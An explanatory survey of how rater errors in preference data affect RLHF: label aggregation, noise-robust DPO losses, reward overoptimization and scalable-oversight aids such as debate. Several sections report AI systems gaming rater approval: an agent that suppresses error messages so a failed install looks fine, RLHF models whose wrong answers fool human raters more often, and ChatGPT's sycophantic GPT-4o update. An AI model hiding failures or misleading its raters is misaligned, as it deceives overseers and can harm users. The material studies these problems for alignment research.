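where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is near zero, even able raters are guessing. A negative β would describe a misleading item, on which abler raters do worse. But a misleading pair with correct answer A produces exactly the same votes as an ordinary pair with correct answer B, so GLAD can't tell from votes alone which one it has.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges doesn't necessarily eliminate error when their votes are correlated. In one of their examples, every judge does better than chance, but on one class of item the judges tend to vote together and are sometimes wrong together. A rule that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate doesn't approach zero as judges are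 added. The error rate does approach zero under a rule that accounts for how the votes are correlated, because it can use the size of the majority as well as its direction.

In the example with the misleading cue, such a rule would accept an 85–15 vote and reverse a 65–35 one. It would need outside information, because a 65–35 vote could equally come from a pair that is merely hard to judge. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their methods on six AI judges. Their best method was right on 90% of items in a relevance test, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed the judges' errors were independent. They didn't test human raters, whose shared errors may follow different patterns.

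Dawid–Skene also assumes that each item has one true label, which is doubtful for questions of value. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to DICES, a collection of safety ratings by many people. The method treated legitimate minority views as incompetence and concentrated its estimates on "unsafe".

### Pairs with known answers

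Developers can detect shared errors by including pairs whose correct answers they already know. If specialists had verified the answers to 50 of the specialist pairs in the example, the majority vote of five raters would be right on about 12. Coin tosses would average 25 and would get 12 or fewer right less than once in a thousand tries, so 50 well-chosen pairs are enough to show that the raters are being misled.

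The choice of pairs matters more than their number. If all 50 came from the part of the data that raters can check, each rater would score about 85% and the developer would see no problem. Developers can easily make this mistake, because the answers that are easiest for them to verify are often ones that raters can check too.

Known answers also make it possible to test directly whether raters' errors are independent. If two raters are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 6.25% of pairs. In the example, both are wrong on 10.25%, because their mistakes cluster on the specialist pairs. Comparing these rates within each field would show where the mistakes cluster.

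*VGGSounder* (2025), a test of models that process sound and video, combines known answers with Dawid–Skene. Its team fixed the labels of a trusted subset, in which each item had five independent annotations, and used each annotator's errors on that subset as a starting estimate. The team also gave its own expert annotators a high initial weight because they had no record on the crowd's tasks. Five annotations are probably enough to decide whether a dog is barking, but five lay raters could all approve the same wrong drug dose, and their error would then be treated as a trusted label.

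Adding known answers doesn't fix Dawid–Skene if the method still gives each rater a single error rate. It would estimate that raters are right 75% of the time instead of 82%, and apply that 75% to specialist pairs too. Separate rates for each field would show that raters are right only 35% of the time on specialist pairs. In principle, the developer could then reverse the majority on those pairs. But the 35% might be an average over pairs that nearly everyone gets wrong and pairs that most raters get right, and reversing all of them would then create new mistakes. Sending specialist pairs to experts or leaving them out would be safer.

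*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues for a different check, in which raters judge some of their own pairs again. It shows mathematically that this self-consistency can measure a rater's quality with less error than comparison with expert labels, partly because people's preferences differ and may have no true label. That is a good reason to use repetition for questions of taste, but a weaker one for questions about drug doses, which have correct answers, because a rater can repeat the same wrong answer.

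### Correcting for errors during training

Some methods leave the labels alone and change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO assumes a flip rate ε and minimises

(1 − ε)L + εL′

Conservative DPO assumes that some share of labels are flipped. If that share is set at 10%, training aims for 90% confidence in the chosen answer instead of certainty. This limits the damage from any single wrong label, but it doesn't recover the true preference. If everyone prefers the same answer and 10% of a large number of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO settles at 90% confidence in that answer and conservative DPO at 82%.

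Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead:

((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 10%, this is 1.125L − 0.125L′ for a correct label. For a flipped label, L and L′ swap. Correct labels make up 90% of the data, so the average is 0.9(1.125L − 0.125L′) + 0.1(1.125L′ − 0.125L), which equals L. On average, training therefore proceeds as if every label were correct.

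The errors cancel only if the correction uses the right flip rate for each pair. In the example with two kinds of pairs, the average error rate is 25%, but it is 15% on checkable pairs and 65% on specialist pairs. Correcting an observed preference q for a flip rate ε gives (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Using the 25% average for every pair raises the right answer's share on checkable pairs from 85% to 120%, which is impossible and makes training push the two scores apart without limit. On specialist pairs, it lowers the right answer's share from 35% to 20%, so the model's preference for the wrong answer increases from 65% to 80%.

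With the true specialist error rate of 65%, the same formula would assign 100% to the right answer. But a developer would need questions with known answers to discover that rate, and robust DPO as published assumes a rate below 50%.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that is less sensitive to the assumed error rate. It largely ignores labels that strongly contradict what the model has already learned. In theory, it reaches the correct solution even if the true error rate varies between pairs, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true rate. However, the assumed rate must stay below one half here too, so this guarantee excludes pairs on which most raters are wrong.

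### Experiments with added errors

Researchers test these losses by flipping a known share of the labels in an existing dataset, training a model on the result and measuring how much worse it performs. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that performance falls faster at higher flip rates. Below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30. This is consistent with random errors, where the number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. The study also found that three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate, though this may not hold for errors that a whole panel shares.

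More recent experiments differ on how much noise-corrected losses help. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness data and used GPT-5 to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) also reports win rates on Anthropic's data after random label flips.

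| Loss | Experiment | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2025 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 2025 | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Robust DPO | 2025 | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 2026 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 2026 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% |
| Robust DPO | 2026 | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% |
| Wang's new loss | 2026 | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

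Conservative DPO offered little benefit in either experiment. Robust DPO made no noticeable difference in the 2025 experiment, but in the 2026 experiment it was almost 15 points better than ordinary DPO at the highest flip rate. Differences in models, judges or tuning could explain the conflict. Robust DPO's win rate in 2026 rose slightly after the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

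Even the data in the column without added flips is noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, compared with 3.6% in NVIDIA's original HelpSteer. The 39% probably includes many close calls and differences of taste. If they were all random errors, flipping 40% of all the labels at random would leave about 48% wrong, and models trained on such data would be unlikely to do as well as those in the table. The paper also notes that preference labels are typically noisier for some items than for others, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

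Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested errors of that kind in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They flipped labels according to features of the pair, such as the length of the answers, so some pairs were more likely to be mislabeled than others. After they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, a small model trained with ordinary DPO identified the better answer in 52% of clean test pairs. Conservative DPO reached 54% and robust DPO 48%, close to chance. Their own method, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and can reverse a label when that probability exceeds one half, reached 71%.

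When an AI judge compared the models' written answers, flipping 40% of the preference labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback only from 67% to 64%, although its accuracy had collapsed. On a second dataset, its win rate fell from 87% to 27%. A developer who relied on one measure or one dataset could therefore badly misjudge the harm.

Xu's method worked on simulated errors but may not work on specialist ones. The researchers made the flips depend partly on length, and the method searched for flips that depended on length. It could also learn what a good answer looks like from the unflipped pairs and use that to identify labels that didn't fit. But a model can't learn how often methotrexate should be taken from correct labels on thank-you letters. If raters favour warm, detailed answers throughout the dataset, a mistaken preference for a warm, detailed answer about methotrexate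 fits the general pattern, and the method has no basis for flagging it.

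## What happens when a model is trained on mistaken preferences?

A mistaken preference can do more damage in training than in a fixed dataset, where it is one wrong label among thousands. Training leads the model to write more high-scoring answers, including those that score well only because raters or the reward model misjudged them.

Suppose a model answers the methotrexate question in three ways. 80% of its answers give the correct weekly dose, and the reward model scores them 1. Another 18% are wrong and clumsily written, and score −1. The remaining 2% are wrong but warm and detailed, and score 2 because lay raters liked such answers. This reward model appears accurate, since it ranks a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time.

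A developer can use the scores without further training by having the model write n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.05 | 6% |
| 16 | 1.28 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.87 | 87% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers helps because it filters out clumsy mistakes. A hundred answers probably include at least one polished mistake, and the reward model ranks it highest. The average score of the chosen answers keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Asking the same lay raters to check the results wouldn't help, since the reward model learned from their preferences.

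Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the standard theory, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, 9% of answers are wrong at β = 1 and 79% at β = 5.

According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), stronger optimization makes any undesirable trait more common if that trait is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the accuracy of scores among the best answers matters more than their accuracy across all answers. An ordinary test set may reveal little about accuracy among the best answers, since only one answer in 50 in the example is a polished mistake.

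### Overoptimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against each proxy. They used the large model's score, the "gold" score, to check whether the answers had improved. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

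Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's outputs have moved from their original distribution. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the earlier one. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000, the most that the researchers tried, would lose a third of that gain.

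Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping the training early, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

The fall in the gold score also says something about the errors involved. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. An answer whose score is s points above average then has an expected true quality above average by

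s × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. With noise of this kind, optimization yields less than the score suggests, but true quality still never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores did fall, so something besides such noise must have caused the drop. Similarly, errors in labels can be random or shared, and training can exploit only errors tied to features of the answers, such as warmth or length.

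However, this experiment contained no rater error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Every failure arose because the proxies imitated the gold model imperfectly. If lay raters had supplied the labels, the gold score would have measured lay approval, and the share of correct doses could have fallen while both the proxy and gold scores were still rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for direct preference optimization and similar methods. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

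More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and searching a larger pool brings diminishing returns. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. The formula also implies that a developer should allow more divergence only as log M grows.

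To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The curve kept its shape when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, which is reassuring about random errors but not about errors that raters share. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

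### Training on specialist tasks

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports two experiments, one in medicine and one in science, that trained models on rubric ratings rather than lay raters' choices. The researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench's hard questions, which differ from its training data. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. In the science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5%.

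A model can therefore overoptimize its reward on specialist questions even when the reward consists of explicit criteria. Raters' general impressions are probably easier to exploit than a written list, but this experiment didn't compare the two.

*ResidencyRL* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning in simulated clinical encounters. Clinicians compared the trained model's work with another model's and preferred the trained model's management plans in 75.3% of cases and its diagnostic assessments in 66.0%. On empathy and tone, they preferred the trained model in 29.9% of comparisons and the other model in 8.2%, with the rest tied.

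Accuracy, defined as the absence of invented facts, was the only dimension without a significant difference. The paper says this confirms that training did not make the model less factual, but that claim is too strong because a test can miss a small decline. Still, the raters were clinicians judging clinical work, and they preferred the substance of the trained model's answers as well as the tone. The result suggests that reinforcement learning can improve specialist answers if the reward reflects what specialists value.

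### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of raters who see only some evidence of what a model did. Such a rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better given that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of the whole attempt, so it rewards the model for how good its work looks.

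They name two failures that can result. In "deceptive inflation", the model's behaviour makes its work look better by leading raters to overestimate it more than they otherwise would. In "overjustification", the model's behaviour gives raters a fuller picture, so they underestimate the work less, but it also makes the work worse. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater reads only the log. The agent has already installed a driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install a second program, which has a 50% chance of working. The total rises to 11 if the installation succeeds and falls to −4 if it visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure brings the total to −5 because the user dislikes concealment.

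After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. If the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they value that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. This is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries, and shows any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
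| Tries, and hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding failures because that looks best to the rater, even though showing them is actually best. This rater is already quite suspicious, but with these payoffs, training would favour showing failures only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a failure had occurred when the log showed none.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite failure. If the second program has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop after the driver. But stopping leaves a silent log, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. The same rater values an open attempt at −2.5, which is its true average. Training would therefore favour attempting the second program over stopping.

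Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, compared with behaviour that is truly best but doesn't look it. The idea of the proof is simple:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If one behaviour looks better to raters than another but has a lower true value, they must overestimate it more than the other or underestimate it less. The proof, which also covers direct preference optimization, assumes unlimited comparisons, raters who choose according to their beliefs, and evidence that depends only on what happened.

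A lay rater of a medical answer is in a slightly different position, since they can see every word but can't tell whether the answer is true. The theory still seems to apply reasonably well. If an answer doesn't mention kidney function, a lay rater can't tell whether the topic is irrelevant or was left out by mistake. Training might then favour leaving out awkward warnings or, with warier raters, hiding the weekly dose among reassuring details.

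In principle, a developer could correct for this by modelling what raters believe about the parts they can't see. Standard RLHF failed in four small simulations, and this correction led to the best behaviour in three of them. But the developer would need to know those beliefs, and even a developer who knew them perfectly would sometimes be left with several incompatible explanations of the raters' choices.

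### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. One task was reading comprehension, in which the model picked one of two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The other was writing short programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in a published set, 34 on average.

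For reading, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on the public's general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. Because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests.

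Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the reading answers. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. All raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

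| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that raters approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False approval rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Depending on the setting,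 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained.

The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more coherently and in ways that looked better supported, while the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and passed simple checks. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and its errors misled raters far less often. An existing method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did little better than guessing here, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

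These raters judged whether a single output was correct, so the results don't directly measure preference judgments. The raters on the reading task also lacked time more than expertise, since a passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed.

### What the critique changed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) challenged the claim that Wen's training setup was standard. It identified two serious problems in the reading task. One was that the reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. It could therefore reward plausibility but could not check correctness.

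The model in training usually lacked the information too, so it could learn little except how to sound right. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and by GPT-4o's assessment about 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to answer the question. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance, at about 50%.

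The critics also reintroduced the missing-text problem while keeping the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. Restoring the two flaws didn't reproduce the original result, which undercuts the critics' statement that those flaws were entirely responsible for it. The choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. Their test was narrower than Wen's finding that approval rose while correctness hardly changed. Only human raters could show whether the arguments had become more convincing, and the critics didn't repeat that part of the study.

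For programming, the researchers found that the training code cut off 30–35% of the prompts and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged the dense code that raters struggled to read, but the researchers did not rerun the training.

Wen's team replied that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They maintained that the effect was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

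The reply is only partly convincing. A reward model without the passage reasonably imitates a rater who can't check an answer. But the paper didn't mention withholding the passage from the reward model, and this argument doesn't justify hiding it from the model being trained. A chatbot answering a medical question often has the relevant knowledge even when the rater doesn't. Wen's experiment mostly left both the model and the judge uninformed, and the critics' revised experiment informed both. Neither tested an informed model with an uninformed judge, which is the closest match to a layperson rating a specialist answer.

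Despite the experiments' flaws, real people did approve more wrong outputs after these particular training runs. The programming result is more reliable because its flaws were milder, but its reward came from two easy tests rather than human preferences. The sizes of the increases are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. Even the ICLR Blogposts critique accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and says this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

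### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the company's longer account, quoted by Willison (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change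 had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model from going out. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had instructions to check tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. Those tests were a poor check for sycophancy because, like the feedback used in training, they measured what users liked in the short term.

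The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about paid raters because a user who gives a thumbs-up has no instructions and may be the person being flattered. A paid rater usually follows written guidelines to compare two answers to a stranger's question. On specialist questions, though, both groups may be unable to tell whether an answer is true. A patient might later find out that the advice was wrong, but a paid rater can't.

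## What helps raters judge answers they could not check alone?

Lay raters approve many wrong specialist answers, and paying experts to check every answer would be slow and expensive. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight have therefore looked for ways to help people judge work they couldn't check alone. These include asking raters narrower questions, giving them advice from an AI system, showing them debates between two AI systems, and setting rules for which answers experts should see.

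### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test these aids in 2021, under the name "sandwiching". A non-expert uses the aid to supervise a model that knows more about the subject than they do. Experts who can judge the subject reliably then score the result. The model is the filling because its ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the design, an aid works to the extent that it narrows the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. We can write this as

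share of gap closed = (aided − unaided)/(expert − unaided)

Suppose lay raters pick the correct drug dose 55% of the time alone and 70% with an aid, while pharmacists pick it 90% of the time. The aid closes 15 of the 35 percentage points between lay raters and pharmacists, or 43% of the gap. Without the pharmacists, the experiment could show only that raters agreed more or felt more confident. If lay raters could already answer the questions alone, the experiment would also show little about how the aid works on questions they can't answer.

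The test also needs a comparison with a rater who accepts everything the model says without checking. If the model is right 75% of the time, this rater closes 57% of the gap and approves all the model's errors.

Bowman and colleagues ran a sandwiching experiment in 2022, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less impressive explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who continued the conversation beyond one turn were significantly less likely to be right. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 70% of the others would score 79%, without ever catching the model in a mistake. This advantage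 shrinks as models learn what people know. (Participants may also have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that conversation hurt them.)

Most sandwiching experiments use quiz questions, but *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the design to software. People without development expertise guide a model as it writes a product requirements document, which specifies what a program should do. An expert who took no part in the writing then judges how well the document matches what the user wanted.

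### Narrower questions

The simplest aid is a specific question, written by an expert, that raters can answer just by reading the output. A lay rater who doesn't know which methotrexate answer is right can still say whether each one tells the patient to take the drug once a week. A pharmacist can write that question once for any number of lay raters. But with that question, raters will catch only the error the pharmacist anticipated, so an answer with the right dosing interval but dangerous advice about kidney disease would still pass.

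Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked raters narrower questions to build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for AI models that judge answers about images. For general requests, three raters marked each of two answers as correct or incorrect and then chose the better one. If the majority found only one answer correct, that answer won regardless of style. With the methotrexate pair, this rule would stop a warm tone from outweighing a wrong dose, but only if raters could tell which dose was wrong.

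In early trials, raters disagreed over unclear points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told them to focus on major errors and omissions instead. The share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Higher agreement could mean more accurate judgments. If three raters are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, they are unanimous with probability

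p³ + (1 − p)³

Unanimity of 61% then corresponds to an accuracy of 85%, and 75% to an accuracy of 91%. However, three raters who ignored the answers and said "correct" at random, 85% of the time before the change and 91% after it, would be unanimous just as often. The rise in unanimity could therefore come from better judgment or from a more lenient standard. Telling raters to overlook minor faults plausibly makes them more lenient, although telling them to look for omissions has the opposite effect.

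A narrow question can also lead raters to miss important flaws. Yasunaga and colleagues started with AI answers that reached the correct final result on mathematics and college-level questions in 30 subjects. They paid experts $250 an hour to check the reasoning, and discarded 40% of the samples because the experts found flaws in it. A rater who only compared the final result with an answer key would have approved the discarded answers.

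Experts can sometimes answer a narrow question even when the full one is beyond them. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such "complementary labels", which name a wrong answer instead of the right one, to estimate a model's accuracy. In the simplest case, each question has K options and the expert rules out one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. A correct model never picks the excluded option, and an incorrect one picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). If m is the share of questions on which the model picks the excluded option, then

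accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)m

With four options and m = 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. The estimate is noisier than one from full answers, because most of the model's errors don't coincide with the excluded option. It is also biased if experts tend to rule out obviously wrong options, which a model rarely picks. The paper therefore shows how to combine many such labels with a few ordinary ones.

### Advice and critiques from an AI

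An AI critique points to a possible error, so the rater can check one claim instead of searching the whole answer. In 2024, OpenAI built CriticGPT to do this for code. For the methotrexate answer, a critic might write that arthritis patients take the drug weekly, and quote the leaflet as evidence. A lay rater could confirm that in a minute. But a critic can also flag a correct claim or miss the error, and the rater may not know when it has done either.

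Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with simpler kinds of help and found no overall benefit in either. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, which is roughly what a real rater knows.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered difficult two-option questions, of which GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly. All of them could talk to GPT-4 about each question, and half first read its arguments for both options. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall. GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of three percentage points on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of nine on the others. A developer might still accept that trade for drug doses, where approving a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

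In the second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and half also received its guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This is worrying for rating schemes that rely on a search engine, because raters may look for evidence that supports the answer they are rating. The model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably give better guidance but also make errors that are harder to find.

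Research on people working with AI in general gives reason for caution. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though the average difference disappeared in studies from 2022–23. Working together typically produced better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI is usually the better of the two when it helps a lay rater judge a specialist answer.

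### Debate between models

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Debate is meant to help judges recognise errors they could never have found themselves, by having an opponent point them out. It can work only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, at least on average.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the mixed results on debate so far in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not improve judges' accuracy on a reading test. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found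 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in the same kind of setting, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. With a single consultant, however, judges agreed with stronger models more often and became less accurate.

Hiding a passage from judges is a poor way to simulate missing expertise. Debaters can often settle a question about a passage by quoting it, but a quotation from a pharmacology paper may mean little to a lay rater. When Kenton and colleagues tested debates without hidden information in 2024, using AI models as judges, the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly.

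Carro's own experiments come closer to lay judgment of specialist questions. The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges without expertise chose between the statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, judges' accuracy went from 51% to about 49%.

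The gain from debate is less impressive than it sounds. Judges in the debate group began below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many who held a false belief about the topic. If the debates had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, and that rise would account for more than half of the observed improvement. Judges in the consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing could not have raised their accuracy. It is fairer to compare final accuracies, which were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. If 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies, as the percentages suggest, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

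Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related statements that the judges had not seen debated, but their data do not support this. Accuracy on these statements rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debates. After reading them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. This suggests that false arguments can be more persuasive than true ones, though the pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges.

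A judge's existing beliefs also affect how much debate helps. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. They judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy, and abandoned correct answers less often. Judges with mainstream views benefited most. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways under both methods, although debate reduced their overconfidence. Debate may therefore help least when a rater starts with a firm mistaken belief, such as being sure that arthritis tablets are taken daily.

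### Sending hard items to experts

Developers can also save experts' time by sending them only the answers that need them, for example those a model judges with low confidence. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the AI was more accurate than human raters when its confidence was high and less accurate when it was low. If people judge only the low-confidence items (below 0.62 in this experiment) and the AI judges the rest, the overall result can therefore be better than either would produce alone.

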